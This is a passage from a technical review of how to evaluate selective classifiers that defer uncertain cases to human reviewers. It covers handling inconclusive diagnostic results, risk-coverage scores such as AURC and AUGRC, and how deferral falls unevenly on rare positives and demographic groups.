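| Positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |

The pattern matches the running example, with smaller gaps in sensitivity because the scans left a smaller share of diseased patients undecided.

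Ma and colleagues dispute the conclusion that exclusion makes a test look too good. If, among patients with the disease, the unreadable scans would have been right as often as the readable ones, excluding them gives the correct sensitivity, and counting them as errors makes it too low. The same holds for specificity among patients without the disease. Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 reviews of 30 studies each, for a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and made 10% of results unreadable at random. Exclusion recovered both figures almost exactly. Intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% of its true value and specificity by 11.9%.

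The dispute depends on why results are missing. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) point out in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that the data alone cannot show the reason. For scans, calcium in the arteries could both accompany disease and make the image hard to interpret.

A classifier that defers by confidence violates the assumption of Ma and colleagues because it is designed to defer the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the example, if it had to answer every case, it would find 95% of the accepted positives but only 57.5% of the deferred ones, for an overall sensitivity of 80%. Excluding the deferred cases overstates that sensitivity by 15 points, and intention to diagnose understates it by 23.

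Neither figure describes what happens once a competent reviewer takes over. Intention to diagnose counts every deferred case as wrong. A reviewer who tossed a coin would do better, finding about 40 of the 80 deferred positives and clearing about 460 of the 920 deferred negatives, for a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 93.5%. The example's reviewer misses only 8 of the deferred positives, which gives a system sensitivity (the share of all positives that classifier and reviewer find together) of 93%.

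Scoring every deferred case as wrong is still useful as a lower bound when nobody has studied the review. It also suits a product with no review, such as a home test that sometimes shows a blank result, because the buyer then learns nothing about an illness if sick and gets no reassurance if healthy.

### Comparing tests that leave different patients undecided

Excluding inconclusive cases causes more trouble when a study compares two systems, because each system is then scored on a different set of patients. *A retrospective comparative study of ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-VL2 for C-TIRADS-based risk stratification* (2026) tested how two general-purpose AI models sorted ultrasound images of thyroid lumps into risk categories. For part of the analysis, the researchers dropped images for which a model gave no definite category, which left 193 images for ChatGPT-5.4 and 174 for DeepSeek-VL2. If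 the models tended to give no definite category for difficult images, DeepSeek-VL2 was scored on the easier set. The researchers label this analysis "per-protocol", the drug-trial term for leaving out patients who did not complete the treatment, so careful readers can tell that some cases were excluded.

Comparing tests only on the cases they decide can also hide a test's main advantage. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (2026) reviews AI programs that use ultrasound to judge whether a heart relaxes properly between beats. The published decision rule that doctors normally follow often gives no answer. In one study, the rule left 42.7% of patients unclassified, while the AI classified them all.

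Answering for every patient is an improvement only if the extra answers are better than guesses. The same study therefore tested one of its AI models on only the patients the rule had left undecided. Given one such patient with the condition and one without, the model ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on this undecided group are more informative here than an overall average.

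### What studies report and what guidelines ask for

All of these recalculations require the six counts, which many studies don't publish. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews that had checked diagnostic studies against the reporting guideline STARD. Of the 1,156 studies in those reviews, 400 (35%) fully reported their inconclusive and missing results. The proportion ranged from 0% to 66% between reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. Shinkins's thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, notes that some studies may appear in more than one review. The 35% is therefore a rough figure, and the papers it describes are now well over a decade old.

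Stahlmann and colleagues, who reviewed 110 articles on statistical methods for the problem, write that most diagnostic studies still exclude missing and inconclusive results or handle them with simple rules like those above. Some better methods estimate the likely result from a patient's other data, and others model the chance of an inconclusive result alongside the accuracy of the test. Researchers regularly use such methods when the true diagnosis is missing, but seldom when the result of the test under study is inconclusive. Stahlmann and colleagues suspect that many researchers are unsure which method fits which situation. They also warn that leaving out intermediate results removes patients in the early stages of a disease, so that the study tests only the obvious cases.

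Under the current version of STARD, from 2015, authors should state how they handled indeterminate results from both the test under study and the reference test. In its explanation, the EQUATOR Network encourages authors to give the number of such results and the reasons for them, and notes that some tests produce them up to 40% of the time. The explanation does not prescribe a convention for scoring them, so a paper that states "we excluded indeterminate results" satisfies STARD on this point even if its sensitivity is misleading.

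STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for studies of artificial intelligence, adds little on this point. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, which paraphrases all 40 items for use in another study, lists the item on indeterminate results as unchanged from 2015. The 14 new items cover topics such as the source of the data, who labeled it, how the model was built and whether it treats groups of people fairly, but not deferral. An author could report a referral threshold under the existing item on cut-offs and result categories, and the deferred cases in the table of results. But no item covers the classifier's forced answers on deferred cases or the reviewer's decisions about them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) criticizes STARD-AI for giving authors no detailed instructions.

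Pressure may come instead from the people who appraise published studies. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, describe QUADAS-3, the 2026 version of a widely used tool for judging bias in diagnostic studies. It has a new section on analysis, and reviewers now judge each accuracy figure separately rather than the study as a whole. A reviewer could therefore accept a sensitivity calculated from all patients and reject one from the same paper calculated only from decided cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) has already applied the tool to 28 accuracy estimates for a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. It rated 11 at high risk of bias in the analysis section, and its main concerns included the exclusion of equivocal results.

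## Risk-coverage curves and the single scores drawn from them

Every rate so far describes a classifier at one referral threshold. A developer choosing between two classifiers, or two measures of confidence, often doesn't know where the threshold will be. One classifier may make fewer errors at 90% coverage while the other makes fewer at 60%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate at every coverage. Researchers usually reduce the curve to a single score to rank many methods at once, but they disagree about which score to use.

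### Building the curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator needs a set of cases with known true classes, the classifier's forced answer on each case and its confidence in that answer. The evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident and records the error rate when only the first is accepted, then the first two, and so on until all are accepted. Each step lowers the referral threshold just enough to accept one more case. The curve plots coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, on the vertical axis. At 100% coverage, selective risk always equals the classifier's error rate without deferral.

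In the running example, the curve passes through 2.04% at 90% coverage and ends at 5.3% at full coverage. The counts do not determine the rest of the curve, because the 184 accepted errors could lie anywhere among the 9,000 accepted cases.

The table shows the full calculation for two classifiers on ten cases. Classifier A gets one case wrong, the one with its highest confidence score. Classifier B gets three wrong, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by confidence. The table also gives generalized risk, which is the number of errors among accepted cases divided by all ten cases.

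| Cases accepted | A: selective risk | B: selective risk | A: generalized risk | B: generalized risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 14% | 43% | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 13% | 38% | 10% | 30% |
| 9 | 11% | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

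A's selective risk falls as coverage rises, the reverse of what a designer wants, because its only error is on the first case accepted and each later correct answer lowers the error rate among accepted cases. Generalized risk never falls as coverage rises, because accepting another case cannot remove an error.

### Five scores from one ranking

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks in the table, which is 0.293 for A and 0.259 for B. Lower is better, so B ranks ahead of A. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes AURC as a popular summary of how well a system defers.

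AURC depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well its confidence separates them from correct predictions. Excess AURC is meant to isolate the second by subtracting the AURC of an ideal ranking, which puts all the same errors last. The ideal AURC is 0.010 for A and 0.065 for B, so the excess is 0.283 for A and 0.194 for B.

Normalized AURC divides the excess by the average excess of a random ranking, so an ideal ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, explains, deferring cases in arbitrary order leaves the risk equal to the overall error rate at every coverage. A scores 3.14 and B scores 0.82.

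Failure AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, used here to measure how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. A's error has higher confidence than all nine correct answers, so A scores 0. Each of B's errors has lower confidence than three of the seven correct answers, so B scores 3/7, or 0.43. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, so B's ranking is slightly worse than random by this measure, though slightly better than random by normalized AURC.

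Traub and colleagues proposed the fifth score in 2024, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It is the average share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. Starting from zero at zero coverage and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.095 for A and 0.165 for B, so this time A wins. Traub and colleagues also derived an equation that ties AUGRC to two familiar quantities:

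AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)².

For B this is 4/7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.165. Put another way, if someone draws two cases at random, AUGRC is the chance that the first is an error and outranks the second. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that both are errors or that one is and outranks the correct one, but that chance is twice the AUGRC.)

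| Score | A | B | Better | What it rewards | What it ignores or obscures |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.293 | 0.259 | Lower | Few errors, and above all none at the top of the ranking | Whether a good value comes from accuracy or from ranking |
| Excess AURC | 0.283 | 0.194 | Lower | Errors low in the ranking | How many errors are unavoidable, though the error rate still affects it |
| Normalized AURC | 3.14 | 0.82 | Lower | A ranking better than random | Overall accuracy, for the most part |
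| Failure AUROC | 0 | 0.43 | Higher | Errors ranked below correct answers | How many errors there are |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.165 | Lower | Few errors, and errors low in the ranking | Whether a good value comes from accuracy or from ranking |

When two confidence measures for the same classifier are compared, AUGRC adds nothing to failure AUROC. The classifier's accuracy is the same for both measures, so the equation makes AUGRC a rescaled failure AUROC that always ranks them in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which compares two confidence measures for identifying rare diseases, confirmed the equation on its own data and so did not treat AUGRC as an independent check.

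### How much one error counts

The scores disagree because they weight errors differently. Suppose an error ranks *i*th of *n* cases. It has no effect until the system accepts *i* cases. After that it is one error among *k* accepted cases, so it adds 1/*k* to the selective risk at each step. AURC averages the *n* steps, which gives the error a weight of

(1/*n*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

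In generalized risk, the same error adds 1/*n* at every step from the *i*th onwards, however many cases the system has accepted. With straight lines between the points, its contribution climbs from 0 to 1/*n* over one interval of coverage, which counts as half an interval, and stays there for the remaining *n* − *i* intervals. Each interval is 1/*n* wide, so the error's weight in AUGRC is

(*n* − *i* + ½) / *n*².

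Each score is the sum of the weights of the classifier's errors. B's errors have AURC weights of about 0.110, 0.085 and 0.065 and AUGRC weights of 0.065, 0.055 and 0.045. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas, and Nazarov and colleagues use the AUGRC formula in their breast ultrasound study. The appendix of Traub and colleagues has (*n* − *i* − 1)/*n*² instead, which must be a slip, because it would give the lowest-ranked error a negative weight.

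Each place an error moves down the ranking lowers AUGRC by the same amount, whereas most of the reduction in AURC comes in the first few ranks. Among ten cases, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.100, about as much as moving one from fourth place to last.

The difference grows with the size of the test set. With ten cases, an error on the top-ranked case has 2.9 times the average weight across ranks in AURC and 1.9 times in AUGRC. With 10,000 cases, it has 9.8 times the average weight in AURC but only twice the average in AUGRC.

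### The argument over AURC

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a description of one chosen threshold, but argue that averaging it over thresholds makes no sense, because a general comparison should also cover cases that the system may defer. They list five requirements for a score that summarizes all thresholds:

- It responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the confidence ranking.
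- Improving one of these while the other stays fixed always improves the score.
- It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the ideal one.
- It works with any measure of confidence, including one from outside the classifier.
- It works with any measure of error, not just right or wrong.

AURC fails the second and third, as comparing B with another classifier, C, shows. C gets two of ten cases wrong, at ranks 1 and 10. It is more accurate than B (80% against 70%) and has a better failure AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), yet its AURC is worse (0.303 against 0.259). Its AUGRC is better (0.100 against 0.165). Comparing A with B does not prove the fault, because A is more accurate but B has the better failure AUROC, so a reasonable person could pick either.

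Traub and colleagues found the same thing with real images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They compared a classifier trained with an option to abstain against one whose confidence came from repeated, slightly randomized runs. The first was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the second had the better AURC. A few of the first classifier's 446 errors, which were among its most confident predictions, did most of the harm to its AURC. The photographs behind these errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may penalize a classifier for being confidently right about a mislabeled case. That would be a serious drawback in medicine, where experts often disagree about the true diagnosis.

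Traub and colleagues tested how often the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters by ranking 13 confidence measures on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. They repeated each ranking on 500 random resamples of the test data. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three measures on five of the six collections. On a collection of everyday objects, one measure rose from seventh to second on the full test set, and another fell from fourth to ninth. On the tissue slides, the two scores gave identical rankings.

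However, a change of rank can reflect a tiny difference in performance. Among the everyday objects, the methods ranked fourth to ninth had AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference of about 12 accepted errors per 100,000 cases, averaged over coverage. The benchmark shows that the scores are not interchangeable, but it does not show that a user would always notice the difference.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended AURC over failure AUROC for comparing different classifiers, because failure AUROC does not reflect the classifiers' accuracy or how much work they send to reviewers. The first reason supports AUGRC equally well, since AUGRC also depends on accuracy.

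Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) reply more directly in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They tested 16 confidence measures on Android apps released over 30 months and chose excess AURC as their main score. They want high-confidence errors to count more, because no plausible threshold would send these to an analyst. AUGRC gives less weight to the low coverages where such errors dominate. The two scores ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order), so the choice made little difference to their results. They concede that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, so they read it alongside an ordinary measure of detection performance.

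Their argument is strongest for systems that accept few cases. The skin-lesion classifier of Shakir and colleagues accepted 11.5% of smartphone photographs, so a handful of errors among its most confident predictions would have made it useless. The argument is weaker for the malware detectors, which aimed to defer about 12% of apps. At 88% coverage, the most confident error and an error just above the threshold are both accepted, and they do the same damage.

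### Estimating AURC from a sample

An AURC computed on a test set estimates the AURC for all the cases the system might meet. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for that value in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. It is the average loss with each case weighted by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of all cases with confidence no higher than that case's. The weight is 0.69 for a case at the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one more confident than 99% of cases, and it has no upper limit. The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more emphasis on confident cases.

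Zhou and colleagues study two estimators. The first is the usual formula, whose weights come from the sums of 1/*k* above. The second puts an estimate of *G* directly into the logarithm and always gives a lower result than the first. Both are biased in small samples but approach the true value as the sample grows. Their error shrinks in proportion to √(ln *n* / *n*), so going from 1,000 to 10,000 test cases reduces it by a factor of about 2.7.

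With few cases, the choice of estimator can determine which classifier has the better AURC. B's is better by the usual formula, but the second estimator favors A, with 0.240 against 0.241 for B. Albzour and Lam use another convention in their Pap smear study, joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the width of the range from 1/*n* to 1. A's AURC is again better by this method, at 0.264 against 0.271 for B. This example has only ten cases, but published AURCs computed in different ways are not comparable even for large test sets.

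Some papers do not state their convention. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an AURC of 0.311 from earlier work on language models but could not determine the range of coverage used to calculate it. Two signals had exactly the same AURC, which suggested that the range stopped at 73.7% coverage, the point at which both signals accept the same answers. But the earlier work reported 0.068 for an ideal ranking, which should have been about 0.01 over that range. The paper therefore reported the area both ways.

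Tied confidence values also need a rule for ordering. Herzog and colleagues average over all possible orders within a tied group, as does *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* Researchers who train a separate model for each fold, or part, of their data also need to avoid mixing confidence values from different models. Albzour and Lam warn that an AURC computed from pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the separate AURCs. For this reason, Nazarov and colleagues compute AUGRC within each fold and then average the results.

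All of these scores need many confirmed labels. If two classifiers give the same answer on a case, its true label cannot affect which is more accurate, so an evaluator comparing accuracy can skip it. The label can still affect which has the better AUGRC, because the two may rank the case differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared classifiers 108 times across nine data sets. Labeling only the cases on which they disagreed was always enough to determine which was most accurate, but never enough to determine which had the best AUGRC. Determining the best AUGRC took at least 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which labels to ask for.

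### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

An ideal ranking accepts every correct answer before any error, so in the running example its accuracy would be 100% up to 94.7% coverage. The real classifier has 97.96% accuracy at 90% coverage, which is 2.04 percentage points below the ideal. The average of this gap over all coverages is the excess AURC. In October 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* traced the gap to five sources.

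Some cases are unpredictable from the available information, such as a scan taken before a tumor is visible. The model may be too simple to learn the true pattern. Its confidence may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set adds random error. The fifth source is practical problems, such as poor training or a change in the data after training.

These sources may need different remedies: repeated labeling for noisy cases, a larger model for a missed pattern, and more validation data for random error. Recalibrating the confidence values is also popular but does little, because it usually stretches or compresses the values without changing their order, and so leaves a curve built from that order unchanged. In an extreme example from Herzog and colleagues, a classifier whose confidence in every answer equals its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for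 deciding what to defer. In experiments on artificial data, images and text, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that methods had to reorder the cases to narrow the gap, for example by combining several models or using more information about each case.

The paper also gives a formula that bounds the gap by the sum of its separate sources. The formula is more useful for listing those sources than for calculating the gap exactly, because the term for a too-simple model, as printed, is zero whenever the classifier answers "positive", however wrong that answer is. Suppose every case has a 10% chance of being positive and a classifier calls them all positive. At 5% coverage the gap is 90 points, but the formula's bound is only 10 points plus sampling error.

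### Thresholds nobody will use

AURC weights every coverage equally, so nine-tenths of the weight falls on coverages below 90%. A hospital whose reviewers can take at most a fifth of the cases can't use any coverage below 80%. In the ten-case example, B's better AURC comes entirely from thresholds that accept one, two or three cases. A and B tie when they accept four, and A is better when they accept five or more. If the reviewer can take two of the ten cases, A is clearly the better choice, with a selective risk of 12.5% against B's 37.5%.

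AUGRC reduces the problem, because a system that accepts few cases can contribute few errors, but it still averages over the whole range. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, the confidence measure with the better AUGRC was 8.2 percentage points behind at the operating point, though there were too few data to tell which was better there. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range when an application rules out some thresholds. A developer who knows the acceptable error rate can instead report coverage at that rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does alongside its area scores.

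### Missed positives and false alarms

All five scores usually use 0/1 loss, which counts every error as 1, so a missed cancer and a false alarm at the same rank have the same effect. As with selective risk at a single threshold, false alarms dominate the result when positives are rare.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, examined which scores rank models as some mixture of real costs would. For yes-or-no decisions with no option to defer, such as whether to treat a patient, accuracy does so only if a missed positive and a false alarm cost exactly the same. The area under a retention curve, which is closely related to the risk-coverage curve, does not match any mixture, because the effect of one error on the area depends on where all the other cases rank, while the cost of one patient's treatment does not depend on the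 other patients. For numerical predictions, where the system could abstain for a fixed penalty, the retention area did not match any mixture of penalties either.

One repair is to weight each error by its severity. If a missed positive is ten times as severe as a false alarm, the 40 missed positives in the running example make up 45% of the weighted total, though they are only 7.5% of the errors. Each error's contribution to the area is its severity multiplied by its rank weight. If A's single error is a missed positive and B's three are false alarms, the weighted AUGRC is 0.95 for A and 0.165 for B, and B becomes the better classifier.

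Lei and colleagues show that weighting errors is not always enough, because it gives no credit for correct answers. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of being right and a loss of 0.1 if wrong, while another has a 90% chance of being right and a loss of 1 if wrong. Their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so the loss-weighted AURC is lowest when the system accepts the first answer before the second, even though the first is 90% likely to be wrong. AUGRC also assigns no value to a deferral, so it cannot distinguish a sensible deferral from one that wastes a reviewer's time.

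Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 2 points for refusing a question the model could have answered, and, for a wrong answer, subtracts a penalty that depends on the question. They tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%. Gemini still scored higher overall, 0.82 against 0.73, because it made fewer heavily penalized mistakes and refused more of the questions it should have refused.

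Such a score depends on the penalty assigned to each kind of error. Lei and colleagues set their penalties by having language models judge which questions would have the worst consequences if answered wrongly, and checked some of these judgments against human ones. Raising the penalty for an unnecessary refusal far above 2 changed the ranking, and models that answer more readily, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, moved up. A weighted total also doesn't show which errors produced it. If a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a system that misses one cancer gets the same total as one that raises ten false alarms.

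Plotting a separate curve for each type of error avoids having to weigh one type against another. *Not Just How Much, But Where* plots a false-negative curve for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs. Among accepted patients who need treatment, the curve shows the share the model classifies as safe at each level of coverage. The study compared ten ways of choosing which cases to defer, three of which appear here.

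| Basis for deferral | Average miss rate over all coverages | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low confidence in the top answer | 63.9% | 43.9% |
| Disagreement between repeated runs of the model | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| Disagreement about the grades needing treatment | 28.5% | 30.2% |

With ordinary confidence, the average miss rate is far above the rate at 80% coverage, so the rate must have been even higher at lower coverages. As the model deferred more cases, it missed a larger share of the patients needing treatment among those it still accepted. A curve of total errors could easily hide this increase.

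The table also shows the problem of unused thresholds. The third method reduces misses by 35% compared with the second when measured by the area, but by only 11% at 80% coverage. At that coverage, 30% of the accepted patients who need treatment are still classified as safe.

Like any miss rate among accepted positives, this one can improve simply because a method defers most of the patients who need treatment. The horizontal axis does not show this because it plots overall coverage, which can be very different from coverage among positives. In the running example, at 90% coverage the classifier decides only 60% of the positives and defers the remaining 80 patients. Its curve would be the same whether the reviewer found all of them or none.

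## Why rare positives are deferred more often than negatives

At 90% coverage, the classifier in the running example accepts 120 of the 200 positives and 8,880 of the 9,800 negatives. Class-specific coverage, the share of one class that the classifier accepts, is therefore 60% for positives and 90.6% for negatives. Positives make up 2% of all cases, 8% of deferred cases and 1.3% of accepted cases.

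Overall coverage hides the difference because it is an average weighted by the size of each class:

90% = 2% × 60% + 98% × 90.6%.

When positives are rare, overall coverage gives almost no information about coverage among positives. In a set of 10,000 cases with 200 positives, a system that deferred all the positives and 800 negatives would have 90% coverage, as would one that deferred 1,000 negatives and no positives. The first system would have 0% coverage among positives and 91.8% among negatives, while the second would have 100% and 89.8%.

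### How rarity changes the scores

A calibrated score reflects both the evidence about a case and how common the condition is. With the two bell curves from the first section, whose means are two standard deviations apart, and a referral threshold of 0.9, cases scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 are deferred. If both classes are equally common, a positive with an average measurement scores 0.88 and an average negative scores 0.12, so both are just inside the deferred band. At 2% prevalence, the same measurements produce scores of 0.13 and 0.003, so the positive is still deferred but the negative is far below the band.

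| Outcome | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positives called positive | 46% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Positives deferred | 52% | 54% | 9% |
| Positives called negative | 2% | 44% | 91% |
| Negatives deferred | 52% | 3% | under 0.1% |

As prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the share of positives deferred hardly changes, but fewer negatives are deferred because they become easy to classify, so positives come to be deferred more often than negatives. At 0.1% prevalence, the classifier defers positives about 200 times as often as negatives, yet it still labels 91% of positives negative without deferring them. Deferral can therefore miss most positives even when it selects them at a much higher rate than negatives.

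The classifier in the running example finds more positives than this one because it labels cases positive more readily. If it deferred no cases, only 160 of its 650 positive predictions would be correct. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, at least half would be correct.

A shortage of training examples has a similar effect. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) removed examples of one class from the training data, retrained the classifier and examined which cases it deferred at 90% coverage. With a plain confidence rule, the depleted class's share of deferred cases rose from 53% to 91% for galaxy photographs and from 47% to 92% for tweets sorted by offensiveness. This class had originally been the most common, so it became difficult because of the missing examples, not because of anything inherent in it. With a rule that also estimates how likely the human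 reviewer is to make a mistake, the depleted class made up only 67% of deferred galaxy photographs, but 90% of deferred tweets.

### How large the difference is

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, measure the imbalance with a minority coefficient, which is the rare class's share of accepted cases divided by its share of all cases. A value of 1 means the system defers the rare class at the same rate as everything else. In the running example, the coefficient is 1.33% / 2%, or 0.67. It also equals coverage among positives divided by overall coverage (60% / 90%), so readers can use the coefficient and overall coverage to calculate the share of positives the system deferred.

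The benchmark compared 18 deferral methods on seven two-class data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases. For 16 of the methods, the average coefficient fell as coverage fell. At 70% coverage, it was below 0.5 for 11 of them. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to classify and defer at the same time, had the lowest coefficient, which dropped from 0.946 at 99% coverage to 0.375 at 70%. At 70% coverage, it deferred roughly 74% of the rare class but only 30% of all cases.

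Pesenti and colleagues found a gap of similar size in chest X-rays. The rare class was pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which made up 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the three deferral methods they tested deferred 38.1%, 46% and 48.3% of the pneumothorax cases. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, pneumothorax would make up about 12% to 16% of the deferred cases.

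They also report that the rare class is most over-represented among deferred cases when coverage is high, whereas the minority coefficient is worst when coverage is low. Both can be true of a rule that tends to defer positives first. At high coverage, the few deferred cases include many positives. As coverage falls, the rule runs out of positives and defers more negatives, so the share of positives among deferred cases moves closer to the overall share, while the accepted cases keep losing positives.

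In the breast ultrasound study by Nazarov and colleagues, malignant cases were deferred more often than benign ones even though cancer was not very rare, affecting about a third of the 811 patients. With a cut-off set on separate patients, the classifier accepted 83.4% of the malignant cases and 94.1% of the benign ones, a gap of 10.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 15.5). Of the 76 patients it deferred, 44 had cancer. It accepted another 46 patients with cancer but classified them as benign. A different type of classifier had a gap of 7.5 points. All the patients had had a biopsy, so the gap could be quite different in a screening population.

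If rarity causes the difference in deferral rates, the difference should reverse when most cases are malignant. It did in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026), where 71.5% of the 5,000 images were malignant. The system sent 708 of the 3,574 malignant images (19.8%) for review. It sent 1,557 images in all, so 849 of the 1,426 benign ones (59.5%) must have gone to review. But rarity is probably not the only cause, because the designers deliberately made it hard for the system to advise against a biopsy.

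### Positives missed with high confidence

When positives are rare, a classifier can be more confident about the positives it misses than about those it finds, so deferral raises the miss rate among the positives it accepts. In the bell-curve example at 2% prevalence, the classifier misses 83% of positives when it must answer every case. With the threshold at 0.9, it misses 96% of the positives it accepts, because it defers 88% of the positives it would have found but only 47% of those it would have missed.

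Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when this happens. They give each case a margin, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. At a given threshold, the system is right on cases with large positive margins, wrong on those with large negative margins, and defers those in between. If the margins of a group of cases follow a bell curve centered above zero, raising the threshold removes wrong answers faster than right ones, so accuracy improves. If the curve is centered below zero, as it is for the positives in the bell-curve example, the classifier gets more than half of the group wrong, and raising the threshold makes accuracy worse.

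Intensive-care data show a similar problem. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions from hospital records and chest X-rays. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. One leading model's AUC was 0.739 with no deferral but averaged 0.705 across levels of deferral. The models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about incorrect ones, particularly for the less common conditions. The average calibration error across all cases looked low and did not reveal this.

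Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration within classes. This may be part of the cause, but the bell-curve classifier has the same problem despite being perfectly calibrated, so better calibration might not be enough. A standard recalibration left the average at 0.705. Giving rare positives more weight in training raised it to 0.764, although the overall calibration error more than doubled.

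Privacy protection can also make a classifier confidently wrong about a rare case. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person in its data. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 points from one class and a single point from another. The classifier got the single point right without privacy protection but wrong with it, and stronger protection made it more confident in the wrong answer. A confidence threshold would then accept the error instead of deferring it. This case is artificial and extreme, but the noise is meant to limit the influence of any single example, and a rare class may have only a few examples.

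### When a queue full of positives helps

A high share of positives among deferred cases makes review more productive. In the running example, a reviewer who missed none would find 80 positives in the 1,000 deferred cases. If the system had picked those cases at random, the reviewer would find only about 20.

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the positives in either queue. With the queue chosen by confidence, the classifier and reviewer together miss 14 positives, as before. With the random queue, the reviewer misses 2 of 20 positives and the classifier misses about 36 of the 180 it accepts, for a total of about 38. The random queue gives the two classes equal coverage but misses more than twice as many positives, so equal coverage would be a poor objective here.

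Deferring positives reduces errors on them only if the reviewer misses fewer than 42.5%, the share the classifier would miss if forced to answer. Reviewers may also do worse on a skewed queue than on an ordinary one, so their usual accuracy may overstate their accuracy on deferred cases.

Slow review is harmful even if it is accurate. At 90% overall coverage, one patient in ten waits for a reviewer, but among patients with the condition, it is four in ten. The classifier would have correctly flagged 46 of the 80 deferred patients with the condition at once, so for them deferral brings only delay. Nazarov and colleagues note that the concentration of cancers in their own queue might increase the yield of review or the need for it to be prompt. Their study did not include the review, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

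### Unequal deferral across demographic groups

Deferral can also affect groups of people differently. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, each with a misleading cue that a classifier could learn. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

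As coverage fell, average accuracy among accepted cases rose on all five collections, but accuracy for the group that started lowest changed much less consistently. That group's accuracy fell when the task was to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the other three collections, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

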